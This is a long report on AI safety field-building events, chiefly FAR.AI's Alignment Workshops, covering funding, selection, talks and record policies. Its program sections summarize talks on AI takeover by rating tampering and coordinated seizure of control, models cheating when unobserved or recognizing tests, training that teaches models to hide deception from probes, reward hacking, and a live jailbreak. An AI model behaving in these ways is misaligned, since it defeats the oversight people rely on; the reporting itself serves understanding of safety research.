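After New Orleans, Open Philanthropy moved from paying for one workshop to paying for a program. *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records a grant of $1.8 million over two years, awarded in April 2024, for what FAR.AI then called FAR Futures. The grant covered events, outreach and other work to build the fields of AI safety research and governance. The record doesn't divide the money among these activities, so the cost per guest can't be calculated from it.

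FAR.AI spent $1,957,949 on events and workshops in 2024, nearly a quarter of its total spending of $8.6 million, according to data from its Form 990 tax return republished by the website Siviq. The events included the Alignment Workshops in Vienna and Santa Cruz and smaller meetings with researchers, companies and policymakers. If Open Philanthropy's $1.8 million was spread evenly over two years, it provided $900,000 a year, less than half of what FAR.AI spent on events in 2024.

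Guests paid for only a small part of the events budget. FAR.AI earned $429,091 from all its services in 2024. Its return doesn't show how much of that came from tickets, and FAR.AI also runs a shared office in Berkeley and does paid consulting. But even the full amount would have covered only 22% of the events budget. Donations, or interest on FAR.AI's savings, must have paid for at least three-quarters.

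The return also shows $576,049 for travel and $433,422 for meals and catering across the whole organization. If FAR.AI paid for any workshop guests' flights, the travel figure probably includes them along with staff trips.

Since then FAR.AI has found more money and more funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced the commitments it had received during 2025 and named five principal supporters:

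- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, which has the support of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

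Most of this money is for things other than workshops. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff, start a technical governance team and support more than 20 fellows a year. It also planned to increase its Alignment Workshops from two a year to three and to reach new regions, including Asia and the "Global South", roughly the world's poorer countries. It has yet to hold three in a year, with two in 2025 and two in 2026. No Alignment Workshop has yet taken place in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. For people in those regions, the cost of travelling to a typical workshop is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the ticket price.

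### Who controls entry

FAR.AI chooses the guests, and a small number of grantmakers decide whether to fund the places. One can fairly object that this lets a few people shape who enters the field. A newcomer who gets in may leave with an adviser and a collaborator, and so have a stronger application the following year than someone who missed out. Hosts who judge applicants partly by their papers and contacts could easily end up inviting the same sort of person each time without meaning to.

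Donors are also among the guests. On its page about the series, FAR.AI invites any "donor searching for impactful initiatives" to its events, and its *Events* page includes praise from James Fox of Schmidt Sciences, with the San Diego workshop listed under his name. Invited researchers who need grants can meet possible funders over lunch, which puts uninvited researchers with competing proposals at a disadvantage.

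There is no evidence that any funder has picked or vetoed a guest. The more realistic worry is that FAR.AI, without being told to, favors subjects and people it expects its donors to approve of. Nearly all of its revenue in 2024 came from contributions, and about two-thirds of its net assets at the end of that year could be spent only for purposes or at times set by donors. The public data do not name the donors.

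FAR.AI argues that money from several sources makes it more independent. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual total, and it offers its tax returns for download. The limit helps protect it from dependence on the companies whose researchers speak at the workshops. But FAR.AI doesn't explain whether money from the AI Safety Fund counts toward the limit, and the limit doesn't address dependence on a large philanthropic donor. FAR.AI called its 2025 funders "diverse" without publishing how much each had given. The amounts matter because five funders who each give a fifth would leave it much freer than one who gives nearly everything and four who add a little.

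The main argument for selecting guests is the limited space, and the alternatives also have problems. Filling a free, capped event like the 2022 unconference in order of registration would favor people who hear about it early, who are often those with the best contacts. A lottery would be fairer to applicants, but it could admit too few alignment specialists to teach the newcomers, or too few newcomers.

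FAR.AI has to choose among applicants because space is limited, but that doesn't explain why it keeps the process private. It could publish how many people applied, how many were accepted and how many guests were attending for the first time, without naming anyone. FAR.AI also partly chooses how much space it has. It hosted roughly a hundred fewer people in London than in San Diego, and it turned away most of the ERA fellows who applied. A smaller workshop may well be better for conversation, but it leaves fewer places for people like Lim.

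People can enter AI safety without attending the workshop. Lim was already in the field when she applied, and it was far harder to get into her fellowship than it was for its fellows to get into the workshop. People FAR.AI turned down could still go to official workshops and listed socials at the conferences. The workshop seems to affect how quickly newcomers meet the people who can help them more than whether they can enter the field.

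Financial aid helps only people who have an invitation. If the reported San Diego prices are right, a student without a grant might have struggled to pay even the lowest, and aid could have let them attend. But without published terms, some people may assume they can't afford to go and not apply. Aid would help newcomers more if FAR.AI stated on the form what a ticket costs, whether aid includes travel, and when successful applicants will hear.

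## What happens at an Alignment Workshop

Guests at an Alignment Workshop spend a day or two listening to talks in a main room and meeting each other in between. The San Diego workshop in December 2025 had opening remarks, a keynote, 12 main talks, 18 short lightning talks, a fireside chat and two panels. It also had breakout discussions and time for private conversations. Other editions had a similar mix. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) describes two days of lightning talks and multiple tracks for 160 people in Santa Cruz.

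### The parts of the program

Organizers use the opening remarks to explain why they have brought everyone together. In New Orleans in 2023, Richard Ngo of OpenAI set the goals of connecting different approaches to AI risk and concentrating on concrete research. Gleave (2023), in *AGI Safety*, then introduced the program's four subjects: oversight (telling an AI system what good behavior is), robustness (making it behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability and governance. Two years later he could assume that his audience knew these subjects, so Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, reviewed the year's advances and failures in AI instead.

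In a keynote, one well-known researcher presents a whole research program, while main talks usually cover one project or line of research. Bengio gave the keynote in New Orleans and San Diego, and Jan Leike of Anthropic gave it in Vienna. In San Diego, Bengio presented "Scientist AI", a plan for a system that predicts what is true without having goals of its own. Its training data would mark verified facts differently from things people have merely claimed.

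Lightning talks last only a few minutes, which is too short to settle much, but guests can use them to decide whom to look for at lunch. Longer talks can help with this too. In New Orleans, Gleave kept pointing out people in the audience whose work he was describing and telling guests to talk to them.

Panels are better suited to disagreement. At the start of the Vienna panel, published as *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), Gleave invited the speakers to reject his division of AI risks into misuse, misalignment and destabilization. David Krueger thought the categories were decent but attributed much of the danger to competition, which leads companies and governments to knowingly take risks. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI, or something as bad, at 70 or 80%, and thought even perfect alignment would only halve it. Guests submitted questions through Swapcard, the event app, and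 voted for the ones they most wanted answered.

The San Francisco workshop also had office hours, when guests could question speakers at greater length. When questions made one talk run over, Ngo, who was chairing, took one last question and sent everyone else to the speaker's office hours later that day. Guests can also book one-to-one meetings through the app, and these took up much of Lim's time in London.

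### San Francisco, February 2023

The first workshop had seven main talks, including the opening, and 19 lightning talks. OpenAI seems to have hosted at least part of it, since one speaker said the audience was "at OpenAI".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the event by telling guests that it aimed to introduce mainstream machine learning researchers to ideas from alignment (*Opening Remarks*, 2023). He blamed the split between the two fields on the "AI winter", the long period when computers were too slow for neural networks to achieve much. Machine learning researchers had learned to expect little progress, so people who worried about superhuman AI sounded absurd to them. Sutskever thought this attitude made sense in the 1990s but not by the late 2010s.

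He also explained why alignment might get harder. People have a good idea of what a system will learn from data they labeled themselves, but they know much less about what it learns from huge amounts of internet text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from a reward, and it can find solutions nobody expected. Sutskever's example was AlphaZero, which discovered new ways to play a game that people had studied for thousands of years. Such creativity is a problem if a system finds an unexpected way to earn its reward in the real world.

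Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, described a traffic simulation in which researchers trained a self-driving car to maximize the average speed of all the cars on the road. With a small neural network, the car learned to merge smoothly, but with a larger one it learned to park on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it, because the cars already on the highway could then go very fast. This achieved a higher average speed, but it wasn't the behavior the researchers wanted. Steinhardt said Ngo had told him to talk only about problems, but he also discussed some partial solutions.

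In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano looked much further ahead, to a world where AI systems run factories and investment firms and write most code. People no longer understand much of what these systems do, so they rate the results of the systems' actions, and training makes well-rated actions more likely. People also rely on AI systems to catch other AI systems behaving badly.

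A system in that position can get a good rating by doing its job or by tampering with the evidence. Christiano's examples ranged from flattering the human judge to faking records and taking over a server so nobody could find out what had happened. If people catch the system and give it a low rating, it might learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only when it won't be caught. Christiano didn't know which was more likely. In the worst case, AI systems could protect their ratings by taking away people's power to correct them. If a single system tried this, the others would stop it. But if many had the same flaw, each would have a reason to join in once it expected the rest to, much as people do in a coup.

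About sixteen minutes into the talk, someone in the audience questioned how Christiano had set up the problem. Developers could build an AI that is uncertain about what people want, the person suggested, and that treats each rating as evidence rather than as its goal. Faking a rating would then be pointless, since the AI would learn nothing about people's wishes from a fake. The person asked how much of the danger would remain with such an AI.

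Christiano called this a great discussion but said he couldn't give a satisfying answer. The answer would depend on the system's initial beliefs and how it interpreted the evidence. The transcript is patchy here, but the listener seems to have conceded that a mistake about either could still cause trouble. Christiano put the chance of the outcomes he was describing in the "tens of percent". He knew of many approaches that might work, but none seemed great. He moved on with about six minutes left.

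They didn't settle the matter, but they narrowed the listener's general objection to the takeover story down to two specific assumptions that researchers could study. Ten months later in New Orleans, Gleave presented a very similar idea called "assistance games" and credited it to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was also speaking there.

Other speakers had different priorities. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, called his lightning talk "For both alignment and utility: focus on the medium term", which suggests less interest in distant scenarios like Christiano's. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, spoke on "Alignment, setbacks and beyond alignment". She was known for testing her own field's methods rigorously, and the next day Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety jokingly thanked her for destroying research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input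 that seem to have influenced a model's answer.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, doubted that anyone would "solve" alignment with a single idea. He thought the safety of AI would depend more on competition between developers than on anything inside the systems. He spent most of his talk listing projects that guests could start right away, such as finding "trojans", hidden behaviors that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. He argued that if researchers can't find trojans that people have planted, they have little hope of finding a plan that a clever AI is hiding. He ended by announcing $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation for academic research on AI safety.

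### How the programs changed

The New Orleans workshop still included a good deal of introductory material. Gleave began with Alan Turing and recalled "a bit of hesitation" among the San Francisco audience when Sutskever asked them to take AGI seriously. GPT-4 had come out two weeks after that talk. New Orleans also had more demonstrations. Zico Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 live on stage, getting it to ignore its safety training and explain how to hotwire a car. Gleave showed a video of his colleague Kellin Pelrine beating KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, by surrounding a group of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. An automated opponent that exploited such weaknesses won 72% of its games even when KataGo had far more computing power than usual.

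By the Vienna workshop in July 2024, more speakers were asking whether safety research was any good. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room. He warned that his own field, which tries to defend models against adversarial examples, had made very little progress after ten years and thousands of papers. In Tan's summary, Carlini wanted alignment researchers to choose their problems carefully and find good ways to test solutions, or they could spend years on methods that don't work.

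Later workshops gave his warning mixed support. In San Diego, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that testers could still jailbreak every leading model. But for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, which he credited to developers' work on defenses. In Seoul, Pelrine thought the remaining work on closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, was mostly good engineering and getting developers to adopt it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were much less secure. He said finding and downloading a jailbroken version of Google's Gemma 4 took fifteen minutes.

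Speakers in San Diego presented many more measurements of problems that earlier speakers had only imagined. In San Francisco, Cotra (2023) had illustrated her talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, with invented graphs. In one, a model trained on short code reviews went on to write code that passed even the most thorough review. The graph would look the same whether the model had learned to be honest or had worked out how good the best reviewers were and cheated only where they couldn't catch it. In San Diego, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had real figures for how often models recognize that they are being tested. The rate was 1 to 2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models.

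Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented related results in Seoul. She told models the chance that someone was watching, and they followed instructions more often as the stated chance rose. This supports Cotra's worry that good test results can mislead, though it doesn't show that the models had a long-term plan.

Christiano's question about cheating also got a partial answer in Seoul. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI had trained models with a penalty whenever a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, detected deception. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the models to hide their cheating. But at some settings, models trained with the penalty worked honestly where they would have cheated without it. Both outcomes Christiano described can therefore happen, and researchers can now study what leads to each.

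The Seoul workshop opened with a panel on why AI systems that beat people on most benchmarks still fail in ordinary use. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that aviation and nuclear engineers never approve a system based on a single accuracy score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and scores them with twelve measures. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and a robust one copes with changes such as a faulty tool or a reworded request. Users can tell when a predictable agent is likely to fail, and a safe agent's failures do limited damage.

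Accuracy alone can hide these differences. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten, while the second fails one time in five on every task. A company could give the first agent only the eight tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks and finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. In Seoul, Rabanser said that models had become good at handling faulty tools but that a change of wording could still make them fail. He also thought an agent working alone needs to be much more reliable than one with a person checking its work. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for, so the results are better evidence that reliability can lag behind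 accuracy than of how far it lags in general.

Noam Brown of OpenAI described another problem with relying on one score. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking. When Brown compared them at equal thinking time, the gap was much larger. A test that uses little computing power could therefore make a model look harmless when it would be dangerous for someone willing to pay for more.

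Regulation had been on the program since New Orleans, where Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems. In Vienna, Helen Toner complained that too much of the debate still rested on speculation. In Seoul, a panel compared institutions that already existed. Stephen Casper noted that the European Union's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, while Britain's institute tests models only when companies agree. Myuhng-Joo Kim, from South Korea's AI safety institute, described a six-month study with Singapore on whether AI agents leak private data. Despite their different laws, both countries found that an agent can complete its task perfectly and still leak data.

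Kim also wanted countries to agree on when a safety test should be compulsory. Many rules depend on how much computing power developers used to train a model, because that is easy to measure. He argued that computing power is a poor guide to risk, since a small specialized model can do serious harm. He proposed also considering what the model can do, how independently it acts, which tools it has, how many people use it and how sensitive the work is.

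The workshops have moved from introducing the problem to measuring it, but this change is easy to exaggerate. At the first workshop, Percy Liang of Stanford gave a lightning talk on standards for evaluating language models. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI admits that one could mistake the day for a survey of unrelated problems, so the common theme of measurement and standards is partly FAR.AI's interpretation. The Seoul talks also covered research on training safer models and discussed at length the popularity of Chinese open-weight models.

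Some of this work also appeared at ICML itself. The conference program included *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and Cundy's paper received an honorable mention. The workshop added a chance to hear such work alongside talks by regulators and company researchers.

### Program committees

FAR.AI has named the committees for its most recent workshops and for Vienna.

| Workshop | Program committee |
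|---|---|
| Vienna 2024 | Brad Knox (University of Texas at Austin), Mary Phuong (Google DeepMind), Nitarshan Rajkumar (UK AI Safety Institute), Robert Trager (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| San Diego 2025 | Adam Kalai (OpenAI), Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project), Roger Grosse (Anthropic and University of Toronto), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (Carnegie Mellon University), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
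| London 2026 | Nicolas Moës (The Future Society), Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind), Daniel Kang (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| Seoul 2026 | Kimin Lee (KAIST), Xudong Pan (Fudan University) |

FAR.AI does not explain what the committees decide. At an academic conference, a program committee normally judges submitted papers. The Alignment Workshop has no call for papers, so its committees presumably help choose the subjects and speakers. They may also help FAR.AI find people outside its usual circles. The Seoul committee had one member from South Korea and one from China, and the speakers that day included researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and Fudan. It is unclear whether committee members also help decide who attends.

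Committee members often speak. Four of the five in San Diego did, including Gleave, who gave the opening remarks. NeurIPS bans this at its official workshops, which makes it harder for organizers to use an event to promote their own work. The Alignment Workshop has published no such rule. On the other hand, the people FAR.AI trusts to plan a program are often people guests would want to hear.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sat on three of these committees, so they have helped plan events at which speakers assess their employers' products. There is no sign that they have kept critics out, and Davies gave his talk on jailbreaks at one of these events. The Seoul committee had nobody from any of the three companies.

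### On and off the record

Everything at the Seoul workshop was off the record by default, including all conversations at the venue and all messages on the event's online platforms, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. A journalist could report a conversation if the participant clearly agreed, either with the participant's name or "on background", which usually means without it. Speakers in the main room could also choose to go on the record, and the organizers then had to make this clear to the audience.

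Journalists may move around freely and talk to anyone, but they can't record or take photographs unless the session is on the record or everyone involved has agreed. They need a guest's consent to publish a photograph of that guest, but pictures of speakers during on-the-record talks can be shared freely. Only registered press and the organizers may interview people for publication or write about the event for a news organization. Anyone who breaks the rules may have to leave. *London Alignment Workshop* sets out the same policy for March 2026, so FAR.AI's policy is not specific to Seoul.

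FAR.AI has posted recordings from Seoul on YouTube, as it did after earlier workshops. Students who couldn't get a place can watch many of the talks for free, often within weeks of the event.

FAR.AI's page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 recordings, which cover the opening remarks, the keynote and every main and lightning talk. The list leaves out the fireside chat with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, the panel of leading funders of alignment research, and the closing session, in which staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI discussed safety at their companies. These discussions were the sessions in which people with money or power were most likely to face unscripted questions. FAR.AI gives no reason for leaving them out, and it may have posted some of them elsewhere.

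Even a published recording can leave out a question. During Cotra's talk in San Francisco, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked one that the transcript marks only as "[Inaudible]", followed by a long answer. Readers can tell that he pressed her about models that hide bad behavior, but not what he asked. Better microphones would fix this without making anyone less candid.

Confidentiality probably helps some conversations. A company researcher who has spent six months on a method that failed could save a competitor the same trouble by describing the failure, but might not do so if a reporter could print it. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Speakers have also been quite frank on the record. Krueger gave his extinction estimate on a public recording, and in San Diego Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored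 them.

People who don't attend miss fairly little of the technical research, since they can watch the talks and read the papers. They miss more about how companies and funders make decisions. An official who hears in a breakout group that a company has skipped a safety test can't repeat it without permission, and the person who said it has good reason to refuse. FAR.AI could help by publishing short summaries of the discussion groups without names, and by asking companies and funders to hold their panels on the record.

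## Unconferences and socials

FAR.AI and its program committees plan most of an Alignment Workshop's program in advance. At an unconference, the attendees make the program themselves, so a student can lead a session if others want to join. A social has little or no program. Unconferences and socials are usually cheaper and easier to get into than the main workshop, and some socials have drawn far more people than it has.

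### How an unconference works

The AI Safety Europe Retreat in Berlin shows how an unconference works, although it was not held beside a conference. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes a three-day meeting of 67 people, about half of them students. Participants prepared talks, discussions and workshops before they came. The organizers put up an empty schedule, and participants added their sessions at the times and places they preferred.

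A discussion leader needs a good question more than a finished result. The leader introduces the question, keeps the group on it and tries to stop one or two people from doing all the talking. Several sessions usually run at once, so people can choose the one that interests them most.

Organizers differ in how much they leave to participants. *MAISU 2026* (Kralisch and Ellen, 2026) announced a free online unconference that left almost everything to participants. Kralisch and Ellen run AI Safety Camp, where teams work on safety projects. Anyone could attend, regardless of expertise, and add a session directly to the schedule, choosing its time and video platform. The organizers suggested that people share their "hot takes" and invite others to debate them. Other organizers keep more control, such as those of a 2024 unconference who used an algorithm to build the timetable from participants'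 preferences and availability.

The obvious drawback is that nobody knows the program in advance. The announcement of an earlier online event, *MAISU*, told readers not to worry about a sparse schedule, because more sessions would appear before the event. Quality is also hard to predict. *Join the Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU)*, the invitation to another online event, warned that an unconference can "only ever be as cool as the people who show up".

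### OpenAI's self-organizing conference

Machine learning researchers used the unconference format before the first AI Safety Unconference. In October 2016, Ian Goodfellow organized a weekend "self-organizing conference on machine learning" at OpenAI's new office. Krakovna (2016), in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning*, describes a schedule of mostly two-hour blocks on broad topics such as reinforcement learning, moderated by volunteers. Goodfellow wanted people to present current ideas as well as completed work.

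Krakovna, Nate Soares and Jelena Luketina moderated a block on AI safety, which turned into a broad introductory question-and-answer session. One participant asked how an AI system could take account of the different values of all humanity. The moderators divided this into two problems. The first is to get the system's values within the small range that people could live with at all, and the second is to find a fair average within that range. They thought people underestimate the first problem and overestimate the second because they pay so much attention to human disagreements.

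The group also discussed controlling a system with lists of forbidden or permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions leaves open any harmful shortcut that its authors didn't foresee. A list of permitted actions is safer but rules out creative solutions. The group's example of such a solution was a famous move that few human players would have considered, played by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol.

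Been Kim brought up a new European rule that gave people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Companies could easily game such a rule because nobody had a good measure of what counts as an explanation. Someone proposed testing whether a person who had read the explanation could predict what the system would do next. The group saw some promise in this but noticed that it could penalize a system for being smarter than the person.

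These are good questions, but the moderators had probably heard most of them before. An open session adjusts to whoever comes, which suits beginners but can disappoint specialists who hoped to make progress on their own work. Krakovna, Luketina and Kim all later spoke at Alignment Workshops, but they were already working on related problems in 2016, so this is better evidence that the field was small than that the session drew people into it.

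Krakovna had more interesting conversations at the event than at other conferences, but also more "auditory overload". She preferred the smaller sessions on neuroscience and on transfer learning, where moderators wrote the main points on a whiteboard, to the crowded ones on popular subjects.

Session sizes also varied widely at another of these conferences, which Goodfellow and Geoffrey Hinton organized with Google in Toronto in 2018, just before NeurIPS opened in Montreal. *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2019) compiles the notes volunteers took. Over 40 people came to an hour-long session on adversarial examples, while five came to one on autonomous vehicles.

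Safety also came up in sessions on other subjects. In a 35-person discussion of practical uses of reinforcement learning, someone gave the example of a system that reduces sickness by killing everyone. The participants agreed that people still had to specify the reward and often got it wrong. The five people in the autonomous vehicle session also discussed whose values a car should follow in an accident. Participants who would never have chosen a session on alignment could therefore encounter the problem in their own area of work.

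The published notes name the moderators and note-takers and let outsiders follow many of the discussions in some detail. There are no similar public notes from FAR.AI's off-the-record breakout groups.

### The AI Safety Unconference

Little information about the AI Safety Unconferences of 2018 and 2019 is public, and neither seems to have a published program or attendance figure. Most of the evidence is comments from guests that the organizers used to promote later events.

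One of those guests was Adam Gleave, who went on to found FAR.AI. He particularly enjoyed the small discussion groups in 2018 and said they had introduced him to new perspectives. FAR.AI later included breakout discussions at the San Diego Alignment Workshop and held its own unconference in Vienna. Many events have small groups, so he didn't necessarily get the idea in Montreal.

Aaron Tucker's comment is stronger evidence than general praise because it describes a specific career decision. In Horizon Events' *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events* (2024), he says that the 2018 event "played a large role" in his decision to go to graduate school to work on AI safety. He wrote this as a guest of the 2022 unconference, so he was still in touch with the field four years later. However, this is one person's memory, and the organizers chose to publish it in a request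 for money.

The 2022 event in New Orleans is much better documented. Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena organized it in partnership with the Center for AI Safety and thanked one donor, Nisan Stiennon, for funding it. People had to apply by form for the 100 free places, and the organizers gave the exact location only to registered participants. They did not publish how they would have chosen among applicants if more than 100 had applied.

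According to *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*, the day ran from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., with a vegan breakfast and lunch. The organizers set aside four and a half hours for discussions and one-to-one meetings, and the 90 minutes around lunch for lightning talks. Participants could offer to lead a 30-minute discussion or give a 10-minute talk, or suggest something else to the organizers. There was time for at most nine talks, but several discussions could run at once. Participants used the Swapcard app to sign up for discussions and arrange private meetings.

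Lummis and Luduena therefore set the hours and the main formats, while participants supplied the content. This was less open than MAISU but easier for a newcomer to follow. The organizers also posted a short reading list that people new to the subject could use to prepare. It included the Center for AI Safety's introduction to AI risk, a collection of resources by Krakovna, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

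Getting people to commit was harder. The reader who found the announcement "worryingly vague and last-minute" liked the idea but wanted to be sure that enough others would come. This reader asked how many people had agreed to attend and what experience the organizers had. The organizers then added details about themselves and the earlier events, along with comments from past guests. Another reader couldn't get into the event's online chat room because the organizers had forgotten to open it.

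People often want to know who is coming to an unconference before they book a flight, but there is no program until enough of them agree to come. A conventional workshop can advertise its speakers. Lummis and Luduena instead listed the institutions of confirmed attendees, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Stanford and Oxford.

Haydn Belfield, a guest that year, called the day "helpful for keeping up with the cutting edge" and for starting collaborations. The event accepted beginners, but apparently it could also be useful to people who already knew the field.

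### The move online

Lummis hoped to hold another unconference beside NeurIPS in 2023. His organization, then called AI Safety Events, asked for between $25,000 and $100,000 to cover six months of work, including that event (AI Safety Events, 2023). With enough money, it also hoped to start preparing events at ICML and ICLR. At the time, the organizers were funding it with a small amount of their own money.

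The 2023 event apparently never took place, since Lummis's organization, later called Horizon Events, lists unconferences at NeurIPS only for 2018, 2019 and 2022. It isn't clear whether a lack of money stopped it, but the organization plainly had far less money than FAR.AI, which held its New Orleans workshop that December. In 2024, Horizon Events funded most of its own work and warned that burnout or an accident affecting one person could disrupt everything it did.

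Meanwhile, AI Safety Camp had started a series of online unconferences. The first, in 2023, had 41 sessions and about 280 registered participants. Lummis's organization, Horizon Events (also called Horizon Omega), helped run the second in May 2024. According to its *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, the event had 40 sessions and 400 people registered, but only about 60 to 100 took part in sessions. Such low turnout is normal for a free online event, and it makes registrations a poor measure of reach.

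Only 19 people answered the survey afterwards. Going by the percentages, 12 thought the event was somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, four thought it was much better, two called it a "game changer" and one called it a waste of time. Horizon Events later told potential funders that 95% had reported a positive effect. This is true of the 19 who replied, but the people who got least from the event were probably less likely to answer.

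Respondents made an average of 1.8 contacts they expected to stay in touch with. The organizers had built their own matchmaking system but thought it worked badly, partly because they hadn't asked participants enough questions at registration. They also wanted to invite more senior researchers next time, which is probably easier during a conference week.

The online format also spares participants the flight, visa and conference ticket, and can cost the organizer very little. Horizon Events thought it could run its next unconference, a monthly seminar and a newsletter for a year on $3,000 in grants, if Lummis put in his own money and worked on them a day and a half a week.

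### Safety socials in the official program

The ML Safety Social, which Lummis helped organize, was part of the official program of NeurIPS 2022 and took place in Room 394 of the New Orleans convention center. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) invited people who were "interested in or working on" safety. They described the event as a "semi-structured" meetup and suggested topics such as AI governance, interpretability and concrete ways AI could cause harm. They also recommended booking one-to-one meetings through Swapcard.

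The Center for AI Safety later modeled the social with a budget of about $5,200, or roughly $15 per person. The grant for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, a year after the social, came to more than 70 times as much per participant. The two events aren't equivalent, since the workshop offered two days of talks and meetings and the social offered an evening in a room that NeurIPS provided. But the difference is large enough that a funder could reasonably ask what the extra money buys.

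The Center for AI Safety used a model to estimate that the social would produce as much benefit as 150 years of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness. This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on guesses about how much an evening's conversation would change the research of several hundred people, and the center didn't compare their later work with that of similar people who stayed away. One reader who examined the model's code was surprised that the center counted a single social as producing about half a year of useful research per guest.

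A social is also easier to propose than an official workshop. For 2026, NeurIPS asked for a one-page document by 5 September, three months after the workshop deadline. Organizers had to describe the activities and estimate attendance. The committee preferred debates, round tables and other interactive formats over a series of research talks. It excluded commercial events and anything with a "political agenda". It would probably accept an evening about AI policy, but might reject one that campaigned for a ban on advanced AI.

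NeurIPS (2025) warned that it would have "very limited opportunities" for socials that year and accepted eight. ICML's *Call for Socials and Mentoring Forums* (2026) allowed the chairs to accept several similar proposals if their organizers agreed to combine them, so two groups that both wanted to discuss safety might have ended up sharing a social. ICML also banned recruiting at socials, so a safety organization could explain its research there but couldn't try to hire people.

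The table shows what recent official programs offered someone interested in safety.

| Conference | Socials mainly about AI safety | Socials on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, Singapore | AI Safety; ML Safety Social | – |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | Agents Safety Panel | Evaluating Agentic Systems |
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | None | Cooperation in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems; Trust but Verify |
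| ICML 2026, Seoul | None | Cooperative AI; Collective, Decentralized Training as a Hedge Against AI Power Concentration |

The two events at ICLR 2025 were aimed at a wide audience. *AI Safety* (Pang and Plueckebaum, 2025) was open to anyone interested in the subject and was planned to cover alignment, policy and forecasts of AI development.

In 2026, neither ICLR nor ICML had a general safety social. The closest event at ICLR was a meetup with drinks, hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Decentralized AI. It was about how AI agents can work together when no single party controls them, and how to stop them from colluding. The Cooperative AI social at ICML had a similar subject and included AI safety among its interests. Someone who wanted a basic introduction to AI risk might not have recognized these narrower events as the place to go.

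It isn't clear why the general socials disappeared. ICML had named AI safety as an example of a suitable theme, so its chairs were evidently willing to consider one. Perhaps nobody applied, or perhaps safety researchers see less need for a general meetup now that so many other events cover the subject. In Seoul, an ICML attendee who couldn't get into the Alignment Workshop had no listed social on AI safety in general. The two closest ones were at the same time on Thursday evening.

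Listed socials also exclude people without a conference ticket, and NeurIPS doesn't give free tickets even to the socials' organizers. At ICML 2026, someone with only a main conference ticket could attend socials on Wednesday and Thursday but not on Monday. A local student with no paper at the conference might find it easier to attend a private party nearby.

### Open events beside the Alignment Workshop

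FAR.AI has added larger and less formal events to several Alignment Workshops. At least 350 of the 500 or more guests at the 2023 evening social in New Orleans had not been at the workshop during the day. In Vienna, at least 120 of the roughly 250 people at the Open Social could not have been workshop participants.

These extra guests weren't necessarily new to AI safety. Some may have been safety researchers who arrived too late for the workshop or didn't get a place, and others may have come with friends. The socials reached people beyond the workshop's guest list, but without a record of who they were, it's unclear how many came from outside the field.

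FAR.AI held another Open Social during the San Diego workshop, from 7 to 9 p.m. on Monday 1 December 2025 at the Omni San Diego Hotel. It invited people in town for NeurIPS and asked them to register by the day before. The workshop charged for tickets and had an application process that began months earlier, so the social was a much easier way to meet some of the same people.

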